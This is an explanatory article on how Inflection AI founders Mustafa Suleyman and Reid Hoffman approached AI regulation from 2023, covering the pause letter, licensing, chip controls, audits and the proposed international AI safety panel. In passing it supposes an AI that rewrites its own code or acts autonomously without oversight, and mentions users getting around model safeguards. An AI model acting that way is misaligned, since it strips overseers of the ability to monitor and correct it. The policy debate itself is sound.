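# Inflection AI's leaders on AI regulation and international oversight in 2023

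## Who were Suleyman and Hoffman in 2023, and where did they disagree?

Inflection AI is an American company that Mustafa Suleyman, Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan founded in early 2022 to build AI assistants for personal use. In 2023, as governments began to draft rules for AI, Suleyman, then the company's chief executive, and Hoffman, also an investor, spoke publicly about how to regulate it. Both men wanted government rules for powerful AI and opposed a pause in its development. They disagreed about how much restraint AI would need in the future. Suleyman expected that within ten years it would require coordinated containment, his word for keeping a powerful technology under human control through a combination of technical, legal and political means. Hoffman thought the means of control would come from developing AI further.

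Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn. He had also invested early in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and served on its board. Inflection AI was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its first product, a chatbot called Pi (for "personal intelligence"), came out in May 2023 and offered friendly conversation and advice. The next month, Inflection announced that it had raised $1.3 billion. Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, led the round together with Nvidia, which made the 22,000 chips that Inflection was assembling to train and run larger models. Inflection stood to lose more from a halt to training than from an inspection, so both founders had a commercial reason to prefer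 rules to a pause, though that does not make their arguments wrong. Fortune (2024) reported on 19 March 2024 that Suleyman and his team were leaving Inflection to join Microsoft.

The rules under discussion in 2023 mostly concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are usually those trained with the most computing power. Companies and regulators used the term "frontier" to separate the largest and potentially riskiest models from all others, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. The distinction mattered politically because a rule for frontier models would bind a handful of firms and would not apply to ordinary software.

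Regulation became urgent in 2023 because the technology reached the public faster than any law did. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022 and released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Polls began to show that voters were worried about AI, the White House pressed technology executives for safety promises, and regulators from Europe to China hurried to finish their rules. Britain called a summit on frontier AI for November. Axios partly credited this urgency to an open letter that had failed in its immediate aim.

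### The pause letter and Hoffman's case against it

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March, and its signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked labs to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It also called for permanent measures: dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, certification of AI systems and liability for the harm they cause.

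Hoffman did not sign the letter. Prakash (2023), in *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’*, reported Hoffman's fullest public statement of his objections, made at the CogX Festival in London on 13 September. Hoffman called a six-month stop "foolish" and a blanket pause "anti-humanist". He argued that nobody could publish a letter and expect every human being to stop work. He also accepted the label "accelerationist" and wanted AI to reach medicine and education sooner. He thought a pause, which its supporters considered humane, would hold back help from people who needed it.

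Events supported Hoffman on the practical point. Axios noted that work on advanced AI was still charging ahead six months after the letter. But the request was narrower than he made it sound. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) limited it to the very small number of developers able to train models beyond GPT-4, and suggested that these companies might welcome a pause that also bound their rivals. Getting a few firms to agree is hard, but it doesn't require the consent of all humanity.

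Hoffman also argued at CogX that larger models could be more sophisticated and therefore safer. He had made the argument at greater length in May to the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023). He said people would keep finding ways around a model's safeguards, and defenders would have to stay ahead of them, as in computer security. He gave the example of a phone that listens to a call from someone who sounds like your child asking for money, and warns you that it may be a fraud. He therefore saw moving fast as "part of being more safe".

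This is a reasonable argument for giving defenders the best available models, but a weaker one for the claim that a larger model is safer in itself. A more capable model may follow its safety instructions more reliably, but it can also do more damage when it does not. The letter's signatories emphasized the second possibility, describing ever-larger models as unpredictable black boxes that acquire abilities their makers did not plan.

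Hoffman still supported some regulation. He told Cowen that developers should test their models against an extensive set of dangerous requests, such as help with making a bomb, and should be liable when a model fails within that set. Users would be responsible for anything outside it. He favored the US Department of Commerce as the regulator, with some attention from the national security staff. He expected an early rule that some person must own and answer for every AI system. He also thought open-source models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, were less safe than models that a company offers widely but keeps under its own control. But he had told Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, that the "slow down" narrative was itself dangerous and that the government should instead ask which particular things people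 needed protection from, starting with bad actors.

### Cars and seat belts

Hoffman usually illustrated his view with the car. He told the CogX audience that manufacturers sold cars while they still knew little about safety belts and crumple zones, and that if society had insisted on having those first, everyone would have come to the festival by horse and carriage. Sternlicht (2023) reported in *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’* that he used the comparison again at a Fortune conference in December 2023. He said there that if the public had considered only crashes and injuries, it would have no cars today and would be worse off. People should pay attention to AI's risks, he said, but the important thing was not to "fumble the future".

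The comparison works if AI's harms resemble car crashes, which are local and happen often enough for engineers to study them and improve seat belts. Bad medical advice from a chatbot and most automated fraud are probably harms of this sort. But the signatories of the pause letter asked whether anyone should risk "loss of control of our civilization", and they wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they had good grounds for confidence that the risks would be manageable. If the first serious failure is irreversible, safeguards added afterward would come too late.

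The comparison to horses and carriages also exaggerates what the letter's supporters wanted. Their pause would have temporarily limited the power of new models while leaving GPT-4 and every earlier model in use. The Future of Life Institute pointed instead to biologists in the 1970s, who halted some recombinant DNA experiments over safety fears, agreed on rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference, and then made great progress. This comparison is also imperfect, because the leading AI labs of 2023 were commercial rivals with investors to satisfy.

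Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director and the letter's organiser, answered the case for speed in an interview with Axios in the autumn of 2023. He said that a headlong rush into upheaval was "not necessarily a race you want to win", and that the general public did not want runaway technologies. He cited China against the view that nobody can slow AI down, because companies there needed official approval before releasing chatbots to the public. He acknowledged that China's rules raised surveillance problems, but took the rules as proof that a government could slow releases if it wished. He thought little of the eight voluntary, non-binding safety commitments that seven AI companies, including Inflection, had made to the White House in July. Hoffman replied in the same article that the people who wrote the letter were "virtue signaling", as though they alone cared about humanity,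 and had thereby lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

Nobody, including Aguirre and Hoffman, could establish in 2023 whether AI's worst harms would come suddenly. But Hoffman did not want to get on the road first and fix the problems later with every AI system. He told Cowen that autonomy was a line to cross carefully, and that if someone had released a bot that was rewriting itself with nobody watching, "we should go capture it or kill it today".

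### The two founders side by side

Suleyman and Hoffman appeared together at a business event in New York on 12 October 2023. According to Axios' *Inflection AI founders on Trump, Twitter and Pi*, both urged the government to regulate powerful AI, even at the risk that the rules would prove ineffective, and both opposed pauses. Suleyman predicted models 100 times more powerful within several years and said that people had never before invented things that could act independently of humans. He believed that coordinated containment would be necessary within ten years, while Hoffman, who was more optimistic, wanted AI to have room to develop further so that tools for long-term human control could emerge.

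Axios paraphrased both men on this point, so the exact wording shouldn't be given too much weight. If more capable AI produces the tools to control it, strict early limits will delay those tools along with the danger. If it doesn't, or if the tools arrive after the systems they are supposed to govern, someone must have prepared limits in advance. Suleyman's proposals for binding rules on the largest developers fit this second view. He could reject a six-month pause and still expect severe restraint because he thought it would be needed later.

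The moderator asked Hoffman whether he would still support AI regulation if an administration he opposed were enforcing it. "I am always worried about things that resemble orange fungus," he said, evidently a jibe at Donald Trump, but he did not answer the question. Two months later he praised President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government, as "exactly the kind of approach" to take. Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office in January 2025.

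Another sign of how the founders differed is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The *Statement on AI Risk* calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and recommends no particular policy. Fortune (2023) reported on 30 May that many industry leaders who had not signed the pause letter had signed this statement, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Suleyman signed it too. The Center lists him as chief executive of Inflection AI and, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, verified signatories by email or personal contact. Bill Gates, one of Inflection's backers, also signed.

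Hoffman is not among the prominent signatories whom the Center displays. That alone is weak evidence of his opinion, since people decline to sign statements for many reasons. His conversation with Cowen three weeks earlier is better evidence. When he explained why autonomous bots called for care, he expressly set existential risk aside and talked about hacking.

### Hoffman on regulation since 2025

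Hoffman has since changed his view of the size of the risk, but his view of the remedy has changed much less. When Fortune (2025) asked him in January 2025, he agreed with Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley that it was time to ease up on Biden-era regulation of technology in general. But in April, *Railing against ‘woke AI’ hurts American success, Reid Hoffman says* (Capelouto, 2025) reported that he still praised Biden's AI order, which Trump had cancelled, and said that bioterrorism and cybercrime deserved more attention than the political slant of chatbots. In October he again compared AI to cars, saying in Inc.'s *Here’s How LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman Says AI Needs to Be Regulated* (2025) that seat belts were a good thing, but "you get on the road and then solve it as you go".

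By September 2026, Hoffman's tone had changed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for slower AI development, and Altman and Musk had agreed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). In *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman (2026) called existential risk genuine. He applauded Amodei's proposals, which included slower advances in the most powerful models and independent evaluators inside the labs. His main complaint was that they left open how ordinary Americans would share in the benefits. He criticised "extreme accelerationists" for believing that speed is safety, a belief close to the one he had defended at CogX. He still rejected an absolute moratorium, because he thought it would hand power to less accountable developers and to hostile states such as China. He also thought it unrealistic to expect global bodies to decide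 what gets built. That objection does not apply to a panel that only assesses evidence, such as the one Suleyman and Schmidt had proposed in 2023.

On 7 December 2026 Hoffman sounded closer to his earlier position. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year*, quoted him as saying that people hope slowing down will let them predict the future perfectly, but it can't. This is compatible with the September essay if he accepts slowing the few most powerful models for safety but denies that a general slowdown would teach anyone much. He expected a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2027. He proposed putting more computing power and work into defence, and letting the development of AI for cybersecurity continue.

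## What rules did Suleyman want governments to impose?

Suleyman built his proposals on promises his company had already made. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists new security testing, the protection of model weights (a model's trained parameters) as core intellectual property, watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and public reports on what each system can do and which uses suit it. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) adds spending on cybersecurity and sharing information about risks. The companies also agreed to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities.

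At a late September event, recorded in full in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Power Paradox*, Suleyman called the commitments an important first step. He admitted that Inflection was already doing some of what they covered, and said that for the moment they amounted to "self-reporting". The companies tested their own models and published their own accounts of the results. In *The AI power paradox*, an August essay written with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, Suleyman (2023) had called such pledges welcome but "no substitute" for legally binding national and international regulation.

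Suleyman's own experience gave him reason to doubt that companies would oversee themselves. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he said of external oversight in a September 2023 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*. He described working for two years on an outside ethics board for Google, which had nine members and no power to block anything. The board fell apart within a week of its announcement in a dispute over one member's views, and Google's leaders then lost interest in giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure.

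Suleyman set out most of his ideas for binding rules in interviews, some in a sentence or two. He usually made clear who the rules should apply to, but said much less about who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Licensing

The most demanding idea was licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI systems. In May 2023, Sam Altman and senators from both parties supported a new agency to license the most powerful AI platforms, according to ITIF's *Washington Confronts a New AI Fight* (2023).

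In September, Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* reported that Suleyman was on a mission to have governments license powerful AI systems so that humanity would survive. This was the reporter's paraphrase, and the words Axios quoted from Suleyman are about aircraft, which he called "unbelievably safe" thanks to "an extremely strict licensing regime". He offered aviation as an example of successful containment, which does not necessarily mean he wanted a license for every frontier model. His most direct remark on licensing AI was much narrower. He told MIT Technology Review that nobody should let an AI update its own code without oversight, and added, "Maybe that should even be a licensed activity". Confino (2023), in *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’*, reprinted the remark, in which Suleyman compared such work to handling anthrax or nuclear materials.

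He discussed aircraft again on 12 October at The Economic Club of New York (2023), noting that every component is regulated and that planes may fly only on certain routes. But he also said that people had never contained anything with AI's characteristics. Aviation rules took a long time to develop, and AI gets cheaper and easier to copy every year. Once thousands of people have downloaded a file, a regulator can't recall it the way it can ground an aircraft.

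Suleyman thought regulators licensing AI systems should look for reproducible behavior and worry less about explaining it. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that few people understand exactly how some aircraft components work, and that the public trusts them because they fail only about once in ten million times. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disagreed. She said engineers have decades of experience in proving that an autopilot will behave as they expect, but those techniques do not work on deep learning systems, which include chatbots. If she was right, an AI licensing agency in 2023 would have had no reliable test for deciding which systems to approve.

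### The chip chokepoint

On 1 September the Financial Times published an interview in which Suleyman proposed a way to bind companies that had made no voluntary commitments. Nvidia's processors were essential for training large models, and he called them "an incredibly practical chokepoint" through which the United States could impose its terms on everyone else in AI. Gordon (2023) reported in *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’* that Suleyman wanted Washington to require every buyer of the chips to agree to "at least the voluntary commitments", and probably to more. Nvidia declined to comment.

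The company had reasons to be discreet. It made up to a quarter of its data center revenue in China, and its finance chief had just warned that long-term export restrictions would make American industry permanently lose an opportunity. It had also invested in Inflection. Inflection had signed the commitments in July, so the minimum version of the rule would have placed no new obligations on Inflection.

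The US government had already barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, and TechCentral noted that it had extended restrictions to some countries in the Middle East. Officials could in principle have used the same powers to attach conditions to foreign sales. But Suleyman's wording covered any buyer, and conditions on sales inside the United States would probably have needed a new law.

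Getting buyers to sign the pledge would also be easier than getting them to keep it. The obvious penalty for breaking it would be losing access to the next generation of chips, which would deter only buyers who needed more chips. Suleyman's own account of the controls on China shows how buyers can get around them. He told 80,000 Hours that the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the rules, probably slowed Chinese developers by 30% to 50%, and that several had simply bought 50% more chips. He expected the controls to be a much bigger obstacle with the next generation of chips. He also thought Americans underestimated the consequences of restricting chip sales. At the Council on Foreign Relations he described the existing controls as "a declaration of economic war" and predicted serious retaliation, though he hoped that they might also bring China to negotiate on safety.

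Even perfect control over the chip supply would restrict only the training of models. Suleyman and Bremmer had pointed out in August that running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one, and that governments can do little to stop trained models from spreading.

### Audits, weapons and elections

When Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked which commitments should become law for all major AI labs in the United States and Britain, Suleyman began with scale audits: "What size is your latest model?" Labs could easily comply, and Inflection already published how much computing power it had. He wanted Google DeepMind to disclose how much computation it used to train its Gemini model.

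An audit of this kind requires a definition of size. Suleyman said in the same interview that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020 and that three years later developers were getting similar abilities from models with 1.5 or 2 billion. A law based on parameter count would soon miss capable models. He added that the total computation needed for training had not fallen nearly as much, so a law based on computation would stay effective longer.

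After a conversation with Jen Easterly, who ran the US cybersecurity agency, Suleyman came to prefer that AI labs be checked by the consulting firms that companies hire to break into their own computer systems. These firms have security clearances and a commercial reason to keep secrets, and they could still say publicly whether a lab met a standard. Academics were the usual suggestion, but a doctoral student who had seen one lab's secrets might soon take a job with a competitor.

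His second proposal was a legal framework for harmful capabilities. It would bar developers from offering a model that coaches people without specialist training through making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or ordinary bombs. He thought these capabilities were easy to document, and told the Council on Foreign Relations that no big developer wanted to enable them. Developers would comply by removing dangerous material from the training data and then training the model to refuse. He conceded that much of the information was already on the web, so a model should be judged by how much risk it added. This is the strongest of his proposals, because almost nobody defends what it forbids and an inspector can check compliance by asking a model the forbidden questions.

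Suleyman wanted AI models kept out of the political process altogether, including elections. He thought a voter should not be able to ask Pi whom it would vote for, or even how two candidates differ. He knew this would take useful information away from people, but said he would still "rather just take it all off the table". Wiblin had asked about legal mandates, but Suleyman described private enforcement, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other large providers forbidding electioneering in their terms of service. He accepted that campaigns could use open-source models instead, but hoped to make the practice a little harder and somewhat more taboo.

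Suleyman's book recommended that companies spend 20% of their research and development budgets on safety. When the moderator at the Economic Club asked whether this should be compulsory, he said yes, and that someone should audit it.

### Systems that improve themselves or act alone

Suleyman wanted separate rules for two AI abilities. One was recursive self-improvement, in which a model rewrites its code or retrains itself and produces new weights. The other was autonomy, in which a model sets its own goals, acquires the tools it needs and makes decisions without human oversight. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that existing law covered a person who used a chatbot to build a weapon but had no category for either ability. Nobody had defined autonomy for software, and the United Nations had been trying to define it for weapons for almost twenty years.

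Besides the possible license, he wanted governments to have "direct access" to developers, so that officials could see whether a company was crossing legal limits. He didn't expect either ability to become an existential threat for about a decade. He said that Inflection was working on neither and that he would step back from them when necessary. The rule would therefore have affected his competitors first, which is awkward but doesn't mean he was wrong about the danger.

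### How much new law did he want?

Asked at the Council on Foreign Relations whether AI needed entirely new regulators, Suleyman answered that existing ones could make a lot of progress. Toner said the aviation regulator should handle AI in aircraft and the drug regulator AI in medical devices, and lawmakers should then look for anything those regulators didn't cover. Toner added that the search for one bill or one agency to cover everything was "never going to work", and Suleyman replied, "Strongly agree." He also called himself a "big fan" of the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones.

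This does not match an essay he wrote with Bremmer in August, which said that AI governance meant "starting from scratch" and that the AI Act would apply in full only in 2026, when models would have "advanced beyond recognition". By mid-September he was telling MIT Technology Review that governments would apply "the same frameworks that have been successful previously". The statements differ partly because the essay dealt mainly with global institutions and proposed three international regimes, while the interviews dealt with national law. Bremmer may also have supplied some of the bolder phrases. Even so, the two positions conflict on whether old tools suit AI at all.

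In September Suleyman told Axios that he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation" than regulate late. In October he and Eric Schmidt called in the Financial Times for an international panel on AI safety, which would tell governments what AI can do and what is coming. Lewis (2023) writes in a hostile commentary, *AI hysteria is out of control*, that they thought the panel necessary because lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of the technology. PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change* quotes their view that "national measures can only go so far".

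In an interview that the radio station KALW (2023) broadcast eight days before the article appeared, Suleyman called for "strong governments and proactive intervention". Even with poorly informed lawmakers, acting early makes sense for scale audits, which would give officials the knowledge they lack, and for the ban on weapons coaching, which needs little technical judgment. It makes less sense for licensing, because an agency that doesn't understand frontier models will approve dangerous ones and refuse harmless ones. Its staff would first have to learn about them. Suleyman partly avoided this problem by proposing that the strictest controls come later. He told Axios that current models did no real harm, and that developers would be "welcoming government in" once models were 100 times larger.

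Suleyman also did not expect law to be enough. Regulation is only part of the ten-part agenda for containment in *The Coming Wave*, the book he published with Michael Bhaskar in September 2023. The agenda calls for a huge program of technical safety research, audits of models, and the use of chokepoints to gain time. Critics would help build the technology, companies would pursue more than profit, and governments would learn enough to regulate well. The agenda also includes treaties against the spread of the most dangerous capabilities, a culture in which labs admit failures, and a public movement to demand controls. The last part is to find a stable balance between openness and control, because delay alone will not be enough. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, Suleyman (2023) explained that the agenda is this broad because regulation "doesn't stop motivated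 bad actors or accidents" and doesn't remove a country's strategic reasons to press ahead.

### Open source, big companies and Congress

Many developers thought limits on open-source models could not be enforced. Someone had told Suleyman that enforcing them would be like trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands, and he called the comparison "absolutely spot on". But he said he had never meant to restrict the models of 2023. He thought it was good that Meta had released Llama 2, and saw no material increase in catastrophic risk from it. He worried that models trained with a hundred to ten thousand times more computing power could give individuals the powers of a state.

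The comparison fits copies of a model better than its original release. Thousands of people can share a model once it is public, but in 2023 only a few companies could afford to train one at the frontier, and a government could have told those companies not to publish. Suleyman expected open-source developers to stay two to three years behind the leaders, so a ban on release would have worked for roughly that long before someone else could train and publish an equivalent. He told Axios that humans would keep control even then, because AI runs on physical chips and cables and the internet is "quite a well-policed environment". That claim is hard to reconcile with what he and Bremmer had written about the spread of trained models.

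Other critics suspected that large companies wanted rules to keep small ones out. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, argued in October 2023 that some big technology firms would rather not compete with open-source models, and that talk of human extinction was helping their lobbyists win burdensome licensing laws. Suleyman had raised this objection to his own view a month earlier, telling Wiblin that his position on open source was "a bit of a total conflict of interest" because he had raised so much money. He added, "Unfortunately, I still believe I'm right."

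His candor doesn't answer the objection, which applies to some of the proposals more than others. A scale audit would cost a small developer almost nothing. Licensing on the aviation model would require lawyers and test reports that a company with Inflection's funding can afford but a university group cannot. A ban on releasing weights would remove the cheapest competition for every company that sells access to a closed model, and Inflection kept its own model closed.

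A more practical objection was that Congress would not act. Suleyman agreed, and told the Financial Times that the odds of legislation were "very low" but that Europe was "heading in the right direction". Bremmer expected nothing from the Senate before the 2024 election. But the president could act without Congress, and Suleyman predicted at the Economic Club that an executive order would enshrine the voluntary commitments within a month or two.

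### What became of the proposals

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Besides requiring developers to share safety test results, it used existing emergency powers over industry to make them report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. This came close to Suleyman's scale audit, and it measured computation, the more durable measure of scale. It did not create a license, and no model known at the time had been trained with enough computation to reach the threshold. Because the reporting rule depended on an executive order, Trump could revoke it on his own, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

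The leading developers have since moved toward the stricter end of Suleyman's list. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier models. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, all three want independent outsiders to test these models before release, and a single US-led body to set standards and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. Amodei goes furthest, proposing a federal agency, modeled on the aviation regulator, that could block a release. Suleyman had praised such a licensing regime for aircraft but only tentatively suggested one for AI. Amodei's plan also relies on the kind of central body that Suleyman and Toner had doubted, although it would cover a much smaller class of systems than "all the AI problems".

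Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, said in September 2026 that it was time for the top labs to coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). In 2023 the first thing he had asked for was a model's size, which is easier to measure but a weaker guide to the danger. A week after his September remarks, he told CNN that progress in China was no excuse for the United States to neglect AI safety, and that regulation could set common standards without necessarily slowing anyone down. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：不应以中国AI进展为由反对监管* (2026), contrasted his remarks with Trump's promise never to hinder the industry. *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further in October and called for global regulation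 with an emergency brake for developers.

Suleyman has also stopped using a ten-year horizon when he talks about control. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quoted him on 1 December as saying "if we can’t align it we should not build it", where aligning a model means making it reliably do what people intend. Each company can apply that rule to itself, as it could the 2023 commitments, so the public will again depend on self-reporting unless outsiders have the right to inspect.

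## What was the proposed international panel on AI, and what became of it?

Suleyman's proposals for national law depended on governments understanding AI, and he thought most did not. He wanted an international scientific panel to give them that understanding. He set out the idea in three texts between August and October 2023 and dropped its most ambitious parts after the first.

### From three institutions to one

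In their August essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Suleyman and Bremmer proposed three international regimes. The first, a global scientific body modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), would establish basic facts about AI and its risks. The second would manage the rivalry between the United States and China by applying the monitoring methods of arms control to advanced chips and data centers, with a third party policing the limits. The third, a "Geotechnology Stability Board", would respond to AI crises and deal directly with the largest technology companies. Its model was the Financial Stability Board, where central bankers, finance ministries and regulators watch for threats to the world's financial system. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the new board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. Suleyman and Bremmer accepted that this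 meant "some level of online censorship".

That power would have made the board much stronger than the Financial Stability Board, on which it was modeled, whose decisions do not legally bind its members. The power would also have been hard to use in time. Suleyman and Bremmer pointed out that Meta's first Llama model had leaked within days of its debut.

By 19 October, only the fact-finding body remained in the proposal. Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, an investor in Inflection, named it the International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) in a Financial Times article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). They called it a "necessary, measured and above all achievable next step" and offered it to the British government's AI safety summit, due two weeks later at Bletchley Park. The other parts were probably cut to make the proposal achievable, since an agreement between Washington and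 Beijing or an international censor would have needed political will that Suleyman and Bremmer had found lacking in August.

Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published a fuller outline by Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Seven people signed it: Suleyman, Schmidt, Bremmer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Carnegie's president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation and the historian Philip Zelikow. Their seven design principles were:

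1. participation by experts from around the world;
2. leadership by scientists;
3. a narrow focus on safety and security;
4. impartiality, including protection of companies' intellectual property;
5. as little entanglement with politics as possible;
6. internationally recognized benchmarks;
7. a stable and independent source of money.

The signatories left open how the panel would be funded and how to win broad international support. They said the panel would "initially" only find facts, and hoped its success would lead to further cooperation, so they may not have given up on larger institutions. But in December, in the IMF's *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), Suleyman and Bremmer repeated the general principles of their August essay and left out all three regimes.

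### How the IPCC works, and how IPAIS would have worked

Two UN bodies set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Governments and observer organizations nominate scientists, who volunteer to assess the published literature on the physical climate, the effects of climate change or ways to limit it. The IPCC does no original research. The scientists draft a report and answer thousands of comments from other experts and from governments. Government delegates then go through the short summary for policymakers with the scientists and approve it line by line. A full cycle of reports takes five to seven years, but a government that has approved a summary's wording can't easily dispute it later in climate negotiations.

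IPAIS would have copied only the scientists' part of this procedure. Computer scientists and researchers would have run it, "rather than political appointees or diplomats". They would have found out which models existed, who was using them and where, what the models could do, and what they might be able to do in three years. They would also have tracked technical and policy solutions without recommending any.

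Suleyman and Schmidt expected leading companies to report to the panel before any law required it, because having a trusted body to report to would create expectations about what a responsible company shares. The Carnegie signatories wanted the panel to protect trade secrets so that companies would share detailed information. If a company refused full access, the panel's staff would have compiled whatever was public.

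The panel would have had no power to regulate. Suleyman and Schmidt argued that a body that stays out of policy avoids the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. This is sensible, since a company will more readily show its test results to people who cannot use them to block a product. But leaving out diplomats means that a government could ignore an IPAIS report because it had no hand in it.

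### Problems with the design

Suleyman and Schmidt said the panel would not do primary research. But a week later, the Carnegie outline had it advance new benchmarks and help produce measurements where none existed. Designing a test for dangerous capabilities is research, and whoever designs it partly decides what counts as dangerous. The IPCC does something similar, so the contradiction is less serious than it looks. One of its task forces writes the methods that countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions, and few people think this compromises its scientific reports. But carbon dioxide is much easier to define than a dangerous capability, so an AI panel would have had far more room for judgment.

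Commercial independence was a harder problem because much of the evidence about frontier models is inside the companies that build them, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. A company that disliked the panel's findings could have shared less the next year. Two of the seven signatories, Suleyman and Amodei, also ran companies that the panel would have assessed. Disclosure would have had drawbacks for both companies, so their dual role doesn't show that the proposal was self-serving. But it made the promise of freedom from commercial bias difficult to keep without a legal right to information. Suleyman and Schmidt foresaw legal mechanisms for transparency but did not make the panel depend on them.

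Suleyman and Bremmer had already made the best argument against the climate comparison in their Council on Foreign Relations essay. Efforts to limit climate change add up, so each country's cuts help. They thought AI safety depended on "the lowest common denominator", because a single dangerous model could do untold damage wherever it came from. A panel could still help by telling governments where the least careful developers are. But those developers are the least likely to report voluntarily, so the panel would have learned most about the companies that were already careful. Suleyman and Bremmer had proposed arms-control measures and a stability board to deal with the least careful developers. Without them, the plan had no means of dealing with the danger it described.

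In December they added that climate policy has one overriding objective, lower emissions, while a government's AI policy has to encourage innovation, prevent dangerous models from spreading and gain an advantage over rivals without starting an arms race. Unlike the IPCC, which has global temperature, an AI panel would therefore have no single number to report against.

### Earlier versions and early support

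Canada and France had already announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in December 2018, also with the IPCC in mind. It launched in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for joint projects among governments and experts, and never acquired the IPCC's standing. In September 2023, at the G20 summit in New Delhi, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for a body modeled on the IPCC to monitor AI risks.

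Demis Hassabis, who had founded DeepMind with Suleyman and still ran it, gave the idea its most prominent support from industry. Milmo (2023) reported on 25 October, in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, that Hassabis said oversight of AI could start with a body similar to the IPCC. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* adds that he hoped this would be followed by AI equivalents of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. His support showed that a leading rival might cooperate, but it could not reassure anyone who thought that AI executives already had too much influence over the plan.

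### Too much work for one panel

No AI panel could work at the IPCC's pace. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN has since created, cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times longer between annual reports and more than a thousand times longer over a six-year IPCC cycle.

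In 2024 researchers at Carnegie, which had published the IPAIS outline, and at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concluded that the task was too large for one organization. They proposed dividing it between two, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The UN would run a slower process to build agreement among governments on broad policy questions. A separate organization would use academic experts to report more often on extreme risks, and the UN could use its work.

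Governments now have something close to the proposed panel. The governments that met at Bletchley Park commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who had signed the pause letter. Its latest full edition came out in 2026. The UN panel began work the same year. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

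| | IPAIS as proposed | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Seven signatories, October 2023 | Governments at Bletchley Park, November 2023 | UN General Assembly, August 2025 |
| Subject | Safety and security of advanced AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses |
| Authors | Computer scientists and other researchers | About 100 experts, led by Bengio | 40 experts from every region, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
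| Evidence | Reports from companies, plus public information | Existing research | Existing research |
| Schedule | Regular assessments | Full editions in 2025 and 2026 | Annual reports, plus briefs on single topics |
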